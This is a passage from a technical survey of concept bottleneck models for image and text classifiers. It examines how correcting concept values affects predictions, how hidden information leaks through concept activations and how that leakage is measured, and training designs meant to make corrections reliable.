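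A normal distribution can only approximately represent concepts that exclude each other. If the correlation in the example were −0.8, setting the first concept to present would lower the second concept's mean to −2.9 and its probability to about 0.05. The model would still sample some combinations in which the wing is both all black and all white.

Wrong corrections are a more serious concern because the update spreads them to other concepts. If the first concept in the example is absent, a user who marks it as present also raises the second to 0.87, and the head may receive two errors instead of one. All the experiments here used correct values. Vandenhirtz and colleagues list uncertain users as an open problem. The simulated expert from the previous section, who was right 80% of the time, would be a natural way to test the effect of wrong corrections.

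### Scoring whole combinations

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, use networks that assign an energy to a combination of image, concepts and class. A low energy means that the parts fit together. The total has three terms:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y)

"Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models" uses three energies to measure how well the class fits the image, the concepts fit the image, and the concepts fit the class. When a user corrects some concepts, the model keeps those values fixed and gives each combination of the remaining concepts and the class a probability proportional to e^(−E), where E is the combined energy and is lower when the fit is better.

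A simple example leaves out the class and has only two concepts, "all black" and "all white". If the energies are 1 for black alone, 0.5 for white alone, 2 for neither and 5 for both, the probability of "all white" is 0.55. Once the user fixes "all black" as present, only two combinations remain, with energies of 1 and 5, and the probability of "all white" falls to 0.02. Unlike a covariance matrix, an energy function can penalise a combination of three or more concepts that are compatible in pairs. Checking every combination takes a lot of computation, because s uncorrected concepts have 2^s combinations for every class, so Xu and colleagues search for the best one by gradient descent on values between 0 and 1.

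Their model predicted all 112 bird concepts correctly on 71.3% of images, compared with 39.6% for the best competitor, although its accuracy per concept was only slightly higher (97.3% against 96.5%). Its concept predictions were also the most accurate at every stage of correction.

But better concepts didn't lead to better class predictions after corrections. The energy model had the highest class accuracy before any correction, but fell behind both a plain CBM and a model with concept embeddings once corrections began. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the other two models' strict bottlenecks, which let a few correct concepts change the class a great deal. In the energy model, the image also affects the class directly through E_class, which a correction leaves unchanged. At prediction time, the term linking concepts to the class also had a hundredth of the weight of the other two energy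 terms. These weights are consistent with the result, but they don't prove that the concepts had little influence, because the three energies may differ in scale.

### Writing the dependencies down

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces CREAM, a model that lets the designer specify the dependencies, which the methods so far learn from data. CREAM takes a graph of which concepts may influence which other concepts and which classes, and removes every network connection that the graph doesn't allow. For a dataset of small clothing images, the graph runs from "Clothes" to "Tops" and from there to T-shirt, pullover and shirt.

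CREAM handles exclusive concepts with a softmax, a function that makes the probabilities in a group add up to 1. If the crow's wing has only the two options from the earlier example, raising "all black" to 0.95 and recomputing the group lowers "all white" to 0.05, and the probability of a crow rises to 0.86 after a single edit. This works only if the concepts in each group are in fact exclusive. A magpie's wing is both black and white, but a softmax over plain "black" and "white" cannot give both a high probability.

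An edit in CREAM can either change one concept on its own or pass the change along the graph. Passing it on takes an extra step because "Tops" depends on a hidden variable for "Clothes" rather than on the value of "Clothes" itself. The model works backwards from the edited value to the hidden variable that would have produced it, then recomputes the concepts that depend on that variable. Suppose the logit for "Clothes" is z₁ and the logit for "Tops" is z₂ + 0.5·z₁, with z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 0.2. "Tops" starts with a probability of 0.43. Setting "Clothes" to 0.95 implies z₁ = 2.94, which raises "Tops" to 0.84.

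An edit to "Tops" changes only z₂, so "Clothes" does not change. This is a drawback when the edit is a correction, because learning that an item is a top also tells you that it is clothing. A stochastic CBM would update both concepts, whichever one the user corrected.

In their main comparison, Kalampalikis and colleagues edited concepts individually, without passing the changes on to other concepts. Nine of the eleven clothing concepts connect directly to a class, and CREAM reached its best accuracy after nine corrections. This shows the benefit of having fewer connections but provides little evidence about passing changes along the graph. They write that the stability and reliability of passing changes along the graph still need improvement. Doing so also requires soft values and only one hidden variable per concept, which lowers accuracy slightly.

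On the bird data, CREAM's accuracy rose steadily with corrections, while the standard and stochastic CBMs lost accuracy after some corrections. The version of CREAM in this comparison also had a side channel, so the graph may not be the only reason it did better. Kalampalikis and colleagues also tried to include Xu and colleagues' energy model, but couldn't get satisfactory results from it in their set-up.

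### Learning that a concept is present, or making it present

In the observational reading, editing a concept means conditioning on its new value. If an edit sets the wing to white, we estimate what else is probably true given the image and a white wing. Almudévar and colleagues describe edits this way, as estimating p(ŷ | cⱼ = α, x), the distribution of the output given the image and the value of one concept. This reading suits corrections, because the true value of one concept is evidence about the others.

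Under the causal reading, the question is what would happen if someone made the wing white. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) explains how to calculate such a do-intervention on a causal graph: delete every arrow into the variable, set its value, and recalculate whatever depends on it. Bleaching a bird's wing doesn't change its belly, even though birds with white wings are more likely to have white bellies.

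The two readings can give different numbers for the same data. In the Gaussian example, the correlation of 0.8 could have arisen in at least three ways. Assuming linear effects, the mean of the second logit would be:

| Source of the correlation | After learning that the first logit is 2 | After setting the first logit to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The first concept causes the second | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| The second concept causes the first | 1.9 | −0.5 |
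| Something else causes both | 1.9 | −0.5 |

The covariance matrix is identical in all three cases, so a stochastic CBM can't distinguish them. Neither can realignment or energy models, which also learn from which concepts occur together. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) therefore requires a reliable causal graph of the concepts to interpret a change in one of them causally. Determining exactly what would have happened in a particular case requires a fully specified causal model, and a partly specified one gives only a range of answers.

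*Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) sets out the standard calculation for a particular case, which is to infer the hidden factors from what was observed, force the variable to its new value, and recompute the outcome with those hidden factors. CREAM's edits along the graph resemble this procedure, but Kalampalikis and colleagues make no causal assumptions and treat causality as an analogy. In their graph for recognising smiles, arrows run from "High Cheekbones" to "Narrow Eyes" and from the facial features to "Smiling". In a real face, the smile raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes, so the graph is wrong about what causes what, though it is reasonable for inferring a smile from a photograph. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* calls a model causally transparent if people can see how its concepts lead to its output, and causally reliable only if that structure matches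 the world.

An auditor may have a narrower question than either reading covers. They may want to know how the head's output changes when one concept value changes and the others stay the same. The standard edit measures exactly this effect, but automatically updating the other concepts obscures it. Suppose a head gives the first concept in the Gaussian example no weight and the second a weight of 3. Setting the first concept to present raises the second from 0.38 to 0.87, which raises the score by about 1.5. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the head uses the first concept. A test of a concept's own effect on the output must therefore hold the other concepts fixed or report their changes separately.

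Some of these methods also let a user edit one concept without changing the others. In Singhi and colleagues' design, marking every concept as set by the user leaves nothing for the network to update. Switching off the covariance in Hoffmann and colleagues' method restores the original CBM exactly. They suggest this for medical models that a regulator has already approved, but it would also let an auditor compare edits with and without the covariance on one model.

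Editing one concept while keeping the others fixed makes little sense when the concepts exclude each other. If someone suppresses "all black" and leaves the other colours absent, the head receives a wing with no colour. A softmax would redistribute the lost probability among the other colours in proportion to their current values, so "not black" might in effect mean "brown". The edit has a clear meaning only if the person says which colour should replace black.

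Another approach is to change the concept in the input and run the whole model again. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes one such measure, the causal concept effect. Its example is a classifier that uses only an animal's colour, in a dataset where colour and species are correlated. The concept "cat" is then associated with the output, but turning the cat into another animal of the same colour would leave the output unchanged. Changing the input also tests the concept predictor, which overwriting an activation does not, but it requires either a setting where someone can change the concept directly or a generative model that can change it in an image without changing anything else.

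## Hidden information in concept values

Setting a concept to its true value can turn a right answer into a wrong one, even when every other concept is correct. This usually happens because the edit erases hidden information (leakage) that the head was using.

### How an activation can carry more than its name

Suppose a model has a single concept, "black wings", and has to tell crows from ravens. Its concept predictor gives 0.73 for every crow and 0.71 for every raven. A person would read both values as "probably black wings", which is right, because both birds have them. But a head trained on these activations can learn the rule

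score for crow = 100·c − 72

The score is 1 for a crow and −1 for a raven, so the model classifies every bird correctly.

Now a user confirms that each bird's wings are black and sets the concept to 1. The score becomes 28 for every bird, and the model calls them all crows. If half of the birds are ravens, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although every edit was correct. The edits erased the difference of 0.02, which was the only information the model had about the species.

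Concept values can carry hidden information even when the true concepts fully determine the answer. In the previous example they did not, since no model could do better than 50% from the true value of the one concept. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use a task with two yes-or-no concepts in which the output is 1 if at least one of them is present. Suppose the first activation is 0.1 when neither concept is present, 0.4 when only the second is, and 0.9 whenever the first is. With a threshold of 0.5, this activation classifies the first concept correctly every time. Yet the head can ignore the second activation and still answer correctly by outputting 1 whenever the first is above 0.25.

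If a user then corrects the first concept from 0.4 to 0 on an input that has only the second, the answer changes from 1 to 0, which is wrong. If all four combinations are equally common, correcting the first concept everywhere lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%. These activations are invented, but Parisini and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a real model. When they trained a CBM jointly with very little weight on the concepts, its first activation followed the output more closely than it followed the first concept.

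The news classifier in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* is an example of leakage with realistic concepts. Early in training, the typical activation of the concept "athletic performance" differed clearly between articles about technology, music and food. There is no reason for athletic performance to be more or less present in food articles than in music articles, but a head could use the difference in activation to tell them apart.

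Parisini and colleagues describe a case where hidden information would make an edit dangerous. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records, so training may hide that information in the activation for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread too.

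### The experiments of 2021

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee X-ray models with only one concept each. If such a model uses only its concept, it shouldn't do much better than a model given the concept's true value. But the jointly trained models did far better, with errors of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for models given the true values. Using all ten concepts lowered the joint model's error only slightly, to 0.42.

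The sequential and independent models stayed much closer to the true-value results. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended. (They also found signs that concept predictors don't look at the named part of the bird, which a later section takes up.)

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, then showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. Their model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always absent and their true values couldn't help with the task. They also used sequential training, so the task had no influence on the concept predictor. The head still got 69% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

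This happens because a predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, and this resemblance is related to whether they are odd or even. The concept predictor therefore passes on information about the digit's shape, even though its training doesn't reward this. Correcting both concepts to "absent" would reduce the model's accuracy to chance.

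In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used concepts with no meaning. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values and labelled each image by which side of each plane it fell on. The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, this time with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
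| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network working directly from the pixels got 99%. The soft values always did better than the hard ones, and the gap grew with the number of concepts. The gain from hard values is more surprising, but it doesn't need leakage in the strict sense, because correct yes-or-no answers to a hundred arbitrary questions already reveal a good deal about an image. So a rise in accuracy when researchers add concepts to a model is not evidence that the names of those concepts matter.

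The amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. On a synthetic task with three mutually exclusive concepts, the true concept values gave 74.5% accuracy. Predicted values gave 95.9% when the concept predictor's output was unbounded and 89.5% when a logistic function limited it to between 0 and 1.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested whether an extra, unlabelled unit would capture the hidden information. The output was whether at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had labels for only two of them. The true values of those two gave 75% accuracy, while the jointly trained model exceeded 90% because both of its activations also carried information about the third concept. When a third, unlabelled unit was added, it did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the two labelled units continued to leak. Some information leaked between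 units even when all three concepts had labels.

### Rounding the concepts

Rounding activations to 0 or 1 would fix the problem in the crow and raven example, since 0.73 and 0.71 both become 1. The head would then have no information to separate the species, and no correction could make its predictions worse.

But rounding removes only the differences between values on the same side of the threshold. If joint training pushed the ravens' activation down to 0.45, rounding would give 1 for crows and 0 for ravens, and the head could again distinguish the species, this time using a wrong concept value. The concept loss penalises wrong concepts, which is why hard values usually leak less than soft ones. Parisini and colleagues count hard CBMs as free of leakage by definition, but they use the term only for models that are also trained independently. A head trained only on true concept values can't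 have learned to decode hidden information, even if the predicted values contain some.

Hard values and independent training both lower accuracy before editing. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi et al., 2026) compares all four combinations on the bird dataset. Soft values with joint training gave 70.8% accuracy. Switching to hard values gave 65.0%, switching to independent training gave 63.9%, and doing both gave 64.4%. Either change alone lowers accuracy about as much as the two together, which would make sense if both mainly remove the same hidden information.

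### Measuring leakage

The measures below use mutual information, I(a; b), which is how much learning a reduces uncertainty about b, on average. It equals H(b) − H(b | a), the entropy of b minus the entropy that remains once a is known.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the class y when the true concepts c are already known:

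I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

For the crows and ravens, the true concept is always 1, so it gives no information about the species, and H(y | c) is 1 bit. The activation identifies the species, so H(y | ĉ, c) is 0. The leakage is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common classes.

With real data, neither entropy is known, so Makonnen and colleagues estimate them by training two classifiers. One predicts the class from the true concepts, and the other uses both the true and the predicted concepts. Each classifier's average loss on test data estimates the corresponding entropy, and the difference between the losses estimates the leakage.

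They checked this on synthetic data where they could control how much hidden information the activations contained. In nearly every setting, the estimate fell as the hidden information decreased, but how steadily depended on the classifier. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable. Mutual information can't be negative, but a few estimates were, which they attribute to noise and implementation limits. Their test on trained CBMs was only preliminary, so the measure needs more testing before anyone relies on its exact values for a real model.

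This definition also misses the leakage in the two-concept example. The true concepts determine the output there, so H(y | c) is 0 and nothing can add further information about the output. The measured leakage is therefore 0, even though a correct edit lowers accuracy by 25 points.

Parisini and colleagues look at each concept separately, which catches such cases. Their concepts-task leakage compares the information that a predicted concept gives about the class with the information that its true value gives. Their interconcept leakage makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* writes the two scores as

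CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)))

In the two-concept example, the output has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The first activation determines the output, so it provides all 0.81 bits of information about it, while the true value of the first concept provides only 0.31. The concepts-task leakage is therefore (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81 = 0.62. The true concepts are independent of each other, but the first activation provides half a bit of information about the second concept. If the second activation exactly matches the true value of its concept, the interconcept leakage is 0.5/√(1.5 × 1) = 0.41.

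The subtraction also has a weakness, since it can give a score of 0 when hidden information is present. A predicted concept that is often wrong loses some of the information that the true concept gives about the class. If it picks up the same amount from elsewhere, the two amounts cancel. Makonnen and colleagues' measure would still detect the hidden information, so it makes sense to report both.

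Parisini and colleagues report that their leakage scores predict how well models respond to corrections much better than earlier measures do. They trace leakage to four main causes: too little weight on the concepts in training, an incomplete concept set, a head that is too simple for the task, and concept representations that can hold too much information. Embeddings are an example of the last cause, and they can leak even after a correction. In the widely used concept embedding model, the network computes both the "present" and "absent" vectors from the image, so whichever one an edit selects can still carry hidden information about the class.

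### Why the concept loss permits leakage

Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage follows from the way CBMs are defined. The concept loss requires each activation to contain enough information to recover its concept, but nothing prevents the activation from containing other information too. In the extreme case, a single activation could encode the entire image and still have a perfect concept loss, so in their view the concept layer is not really a bottleneck.

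If this is right, activations should also contain information that is useless for the task, since nothing removes it. Almudévar and colleagues tested this on Shapes3D, a set of simple images that vary in a few known factors. The task was to name an object's shape, and orientation was neither a concept nor relevant to the answer. The standard CBM's activations still reduced uncertainty about orientation by about 21% beyond what the true concepts did.

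To fix this, they add a term to the training loss that reduces I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information that activation zⱼ gives about the image x once the true concept cⱼ is known. For a yes-or-no concept, the term pulls the activation towards 3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent, with a penalty that grows with the squared distance from that target. Training also adds random noise with a variance of 1. A weight γ sets the strength of the penalty.

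The noise hides small differences. As logits, the crows' 0.73 and the ravens' 0.71 are only 0.1 apart. With the noise, the best possible guess of the species from the activation would be right only 52% of the time. Because the targets are fixed, an edit can set a concept to "present" by writing 3, the training target, instead of a percentile.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues deliberately left some useful factors out of the concept lists. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those factors the activations removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. MPI3D is another set of images with known factors, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs.

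| Dataset | Hidden information: standard CBM | Hidden information: strongest penalty | Accuracy: standard CBM | Accuracy: strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Almudévar and colleagues say that the loss of accuracy shouldn't count against the method, because it shows that the predictions rely less on hidden information. The first two rows strongly support this argument. The accuracy with the strongest penalty shows that the listed concepts reveal little about the object's shape. The standard CBM was still almost always right, so nearly all of its accuracy on these images came from information that no concept name covers.

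That defence is less convincing for the photographs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3.3 points while the hidden information barely changed. On the birds, the hidden information fell by about as much as it varies between training runs. A weaker penalty did not reduce accuracy on the birds (78.3%), but it removed less hidden information.

Even so, the penalty improved the correction curves. In standard CBMs, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error. Models with a weak or medium penalty gained the most from corrections on CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, especially when some concepts stayed uncorrected. On the animal dataset, where there was little hidden information, corrections had almost the same effect on all the models.

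### Two training methods from 2026

Galliamov and colleagues also add a penalty on information, but a broader one. Their main version adds β·I(x; ĉ) to the usual task and concept losses, where I(x; ĉ) is all the information that the predicted concepts give about the image. A prediction depends on the true concepts only through the image, so this quantity splits into two parts:

I(x; ĉ) = I(c; ĉ) + I(x; ĉ | c)

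The first part is the information that the concepts are supposed to carry, and the second is the hidden information that Almudévar and colleagues target. The penalty applies to both parts, so it also works against the concept loss.

It changed accuracy before editing only slightly, and mostly for the better. For the soft joint model, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.6% on the birds and fell from 87.6% to 87.4% on the animals. Across the seven types of CBM tested on the animals, the main version never lowered accuracy by more than half a point, and a variant with a simpler formula lowered it by at most 1.3 points. Leakage between concepts in the soft joint bird model, measured by the older Oracle Impurity Score, fell from 4.69 to 2.00.

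The correction curves changed more. When a program corrected groups of concepts in random order, accuracy in the standard soft joint model dipped midway, while the models with the penalty improved with each group. The penalty raised accuracy, averaged over the whole curve, from 84.8% to 92.2% on the animals and from 54.4% to 64.6% on the birds. The bird average doesn't fit the other results, because accuracy that starts at 72.6% and rises with every group can't average 64.6%, so the two experiments must differ in set-up or scale.

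When Galliamov and colleagues replaced 64 of the 112 bird concepts with random ones, the advantage disappeared, and the average was 29.3% with the penalty and 32.1% without it. One would expect this if the penalty makes a model depend more on its concepts.

It is less clear that the penalty works for the stated reason. It is supposed to reduce the information about the image in the concepts, but Galliamov and colleagues found that standard CBMs often had less of this information than the models with the penalty. They suggest that standard CBMs discard useful information along with the rest. Results also barely changed as β went from 0.1 to 0.9. Unlike standard CBMs, the models with the penalty also add random noise to the concept values. As the crow example shows, noise alone can hide small differences, so some of the improvement may come from the noise.

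The method in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, called f-CBM, puts a leakage score directly into the training loss. For each concept, it adds

([Î(ĉᵢ; y) − Î(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))²

where Î is a smooth estimate of the mutual information, which training can follow downhill. This is the concepts-task leakage with a square in place of the cut-off at zero, so it also penalises an activation that gives less information about the class than the true concept does. The second change is a more flexible head, which passes each concept through its own learned curve before adding up the results. With such a head, training has less reason to hide information in the concepts to make up for a head that is too simple.

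The main test used news articles with photographs in four categories, with 195 concepts. The leakage loss reduced concepts-task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. It also reduced leakage between concepts, which it wasn't designed to do. The flexible head reduced concepts-task leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error, with almost no change in accuracy. The complete f-CBM reached 97.7% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for a network without concepts and 97.3% for an independently trained CBM.

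The researchers then corrected concepts one at a time, starting with those whose correction had helped most on validation data. Only f-CBM improved consistently. The independent CBM improved at first, then levelled off and got slightly worse. A design that absorbs hidden information in a side channel during training, then removes the channel, lost accuracy as concepts were corrected. Its concepts-task leakage was 0.377, against 0.005 for f-CBM. This ordering fits the idea that corrections do harm by erasing hidden information, but f-CBM had only 2.3 points left to gain on this task.

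f-CBM's advantage in leakage was also less consistent on bird photographs. With the larger of two base networks, it classified 15 species with 85.3% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for the independent CBM, but its leakage was higher (0.045 vs. 0.025).

The "true" concept values in these tests came from a program, not from human labels. The program scored how similar each article and photograph was to the name of each concept, and corrections replaced the model's values with those scores. Because the scores are continuous, they too can carry hidden information about the class, as 0.73 and 0.71 did for the crows and ravens. The leakage loss doesn't penalise an activation for class information that the score also contains.

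## Incomplete concept sets and corrections that make predictions worse

A concept set is incomplete when knowing the true values of all its concepts still leaves doubt about the right output. In the previous section, "black wings" was an incomplete set for telling crows from ravens. A CBM with such a set can match an ordinary network only if information about the answer reaches the output some other way. This happens unintentionally through leakage, but many designers instead add a side channel, a path to the output that bypasses the named concepts.

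Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, trained models on the bird and animal datasets with all the concepts, and then with a random quarter of the bird concepts and a random tenth of the animal concepts. The last two rows of the table show designs that let extra information through, and the rest of this section explains how they work.

| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, a quarter | Animals, all concepts | Animals, a tenth |
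|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Standard CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

With fewer concepts, the standard CBM lost 14.5 points on the birds and 11.2 on the animals. The other two designs lost at most about two points.

### Hybrid CBMs

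A hybrid CBM adds unlabelled units to the concept layer. Its head computes f(ĉ, z), where ĉ is the vector of named concepts and z is the vector of extra units. An edit changes ĉ and leaves z alone. (The section on Steerling-8B covers side channels in language models.)

Designers hope that the extra units will learn whatever the named concepts lack. But in the three-concept experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the extra unit sometimes carried information about the two named concepts. The head can then get information about a named concept from two places, and an edit changes only one of them.

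*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) found that correcting the concepts of hybrid CBMs barely helped, and that setting them to wrong values did little damage. The hybrid models were very accurate before any edit, but standard CBMs overtook them after several corrections. The hybrid models predicted their concepts about as accurately as the other designs did, so accurate concept predictions are not evidence that the head uses them.

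*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) reports similar evidence. In a test on artificial images of shapes, the concepts carried no information about the class, yet the hybrid models did as well as a network without concepts. In a test on the bird images, rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 made a standard CBM much less accurate but hardly affected the hybrids. Training can apparently give the concept units very low weights when the side channel is good enough. This protects accuracy when the concepts are poor, but it also makes the concepts useless for editing.

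### Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model (CEM) has no separate side channel. Instead, as the previous section mentioned, it computes a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept from the image. It also predicts a probability p̂ that the concept is present, and the head receives the mixture

p̂ · (present vector) + (1 − p̂) · (absent vector)

Suppose the present vector for "black wings" is (2, 0.3) for a crow and (2, −0.3) for a raven, and the absent vector is (−1, 0) for both. If the model wrongly predicts a probability p̂ of 0.1 that a crow has black wings, the head receives (−0.7, 0.03). Changing p̂ to 1 corrects the concept, and the head then receives (2, 0.3). For a raven, the same correction gives (2, −0.3). The second number still separates the two species, whereas in the previous section, where the activation was a single number, the correction erased the difference.

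Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained the head to handle edits, using a procedure called RandInt that sets each concept's probability to its true value with a 25% chance at every training step. CEMs trained with RandInt responded much better to corrections than CEMs trained without it, and better than standard CBMs. The other designs they tried didn't get the same benefit from RandInt.

CEMs also lost little accuracy after a few wrong edits. The researchers suggest that the wrong vector still carries useful information about the task. This helps a user who makes a mistake, but it makes suppression and forcing harder to interpret. If someone suppresses "black wings" and the model still predicts "crow", this may be because the vector for the concept's absence also contains evidence of a crow.

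The vectors can hold much more information than the concepts they are named for. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CEM on 28 of the 112 bird concepts, then fitted a linear model to predict the other 84 from its vectors. The linear model was right 94.3% of the time. Always answering "absent" would be right at least three-quarters of the time, because most birds lack most of the attributes, but 94.3% is still much higher. The researchers consider this a strength because the vectors capture meaningful features of the bird. However, a user who switches one named concept may also change the model's information about many others.

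### Training on simulated edits

*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) argued that CBMs respond unreliably to corrections because ordinary training never includes any. RandInt includes some, but it chooses them at random and penalises a wrong answer equally after one correction or twenty, so it doesn't reward a model for doing better with more help.

Their model, IntCEM, has the same structure as a CEM plus a small network, called the policy, that chooses which concept to correct next. Each training step simulates a session with a user:

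1. A program corrects a random starting set of concepts and draws a number T of further corrections.
2. The policy picks T more concepts, one after another, and the program sets each to its true value.
3. The program computes the task loss before and after those T corrections and combines them as (L_before + γᵀ · L_after) / (1 + γᵀ), where γ is at least 1.

With γ = 1.1, for example, the prediction made after five corrections counts 1.6 times as much as the first, and the one made after ten counts 2.6 times as much. The penalty for a wrong prediction therefore grows with the number of corrections.

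The policy learns by imitating an oracle that has access to the right answers and always corrects the concept that would most raise the probability of the right class. Earlier selection rules, such as the expected-change rule, favor large changes in the output, whether toward or away from the right class. The policy does not need the oracle at test time.

IntCEM responded to corrections better than the earlier designs, and in the 2025 comparison it was still the best of them on ordinary test images. However, its accuracy on the bird images before any edit was 73.3%, compared with 76.7% for a CEM. Its concept predictions were also worse, scoring 84.3% against the CEM's 89.6% on a measure of how well a model ranks images with a concept above images without it, where 50% is chance.

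### Corrections on unusual images

A person can still easily read a bird photograph with some random specks, so corrections should be most useful here. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* by adding black and white specks to the test images. With a quarter of the bird concepts and 5% of the pixels corrupted, the CEM's accuracy before edits fell from 74.4% to 24.1%.

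Correcting every concept did not bring the CEM back to its accuracy on clean images. A standard CBM recovered fully, because once a user has set all its concepts, the head receives the same 0s and 1s whatever the image looks like. A correction in a CEM selects the right vector, but the network computed that vector from the noisy image, so it may be unlike anything the head received in training. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. They found the same weakness in hybrid CBMs, where editing the concepts does not remove the noise's effect on the side channel.

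Their own design, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed "present" vector and a fixed "absent" vector that are the same for every image. It then adds a residual vector computed from the image, scaled by how sure the model is of the concept:

present vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p̂)) · residual

H is the entropy, in bits, of the predicted probability p̂. It is 1 when p̂ is 0.5 and 0 when p̂ is 0 or 1. A probability of 0.99 keeps 92% of the residual, while 0.7 keeps only 12%. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on noisy images, so the residual shrinks and a correction has nearly the same effect as in a standard CBM. Training also drops residuals at random and penalises wrong answers when the head receives only the fixed vectors for the true concepts.

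The researchers set a minimum standard that, on any kind of image, a model should be at least as accurate after a correction as the best classifier that knows only the corrected concept values. Of the designs that stay accurate with incomplete sets, only MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images. It failed on CIFAR-10 and, for part of the curve, on celebrity faces, two datasets with unreliable concept labels. Its largest lead was on noisy animal images with a tenth of the concepts, where its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than the CEM's and 41% higher than IntCEM's.

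MixCEM's protection depends on the model having low confidence in its concept predictions for unusual images. If it predicts a concept wrongly with high confidence, the residual stays at nearly full strength, so a correction would fix the concept but still pass on the unusual image's effect on the rest of the vector.

### A correction that spoils a right answer

A side channel can also make corrections harmful on ordinary images. Suppose the label y equals a concept c, and the model outputs ĉ + z, where ĉ is the predicted concept and z is the side channel's output. Training optimizes only the sum, so the side channel can learn z = y − ĉ, which cancels the concept predictor's mistakes.

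| True concept c | Predicted ĉ | Side channel z | Output before editing | Output with ĉ set to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The unedited model is always right. In the second row, correcting ĉ from 0 to 1 adds the missing 1 a second time, and the output becomes 2. Every correction that changes ĉ makes the output wrong. If the concept predictor is wrong on 10% of images, correcting all those predictions raises the average squared error from 0 to 0.1.

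In this example, the side channel causes the problem because it still contains an adjustment for an error that the edit has removed. The concept set is complete, since c determines y. Unlike the edit in the crows and ravens example, this one doesn't erase hidden information.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who was lead author on the three embedding papers, has since argued in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (June 2026) that researchers should stop trying to remove leakage altogether. He starts from the point that most real concept sets are incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Even CBMs with automatically generated concepts are usually less accurate than ordinary networks. A model that uses only the named concepts must therefore give up accuracy, and he doubts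 that many users would accept that.

He calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information and leaves the named concepts in a place where edits can reach them. For a hybrid CBM with side channel z, this gives two conditions, in the notation of the previous section:

- **Sufficiency:** I(y; z | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). The side channel carries all the information about the answer that the image contains and the true concepts lack.
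- **Localisation:** I(y; ĉᵢ | z, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ). Here, the subscript −i means all concepts except i. The unit for a concept adds as much information about the answer to the rest of the model's representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

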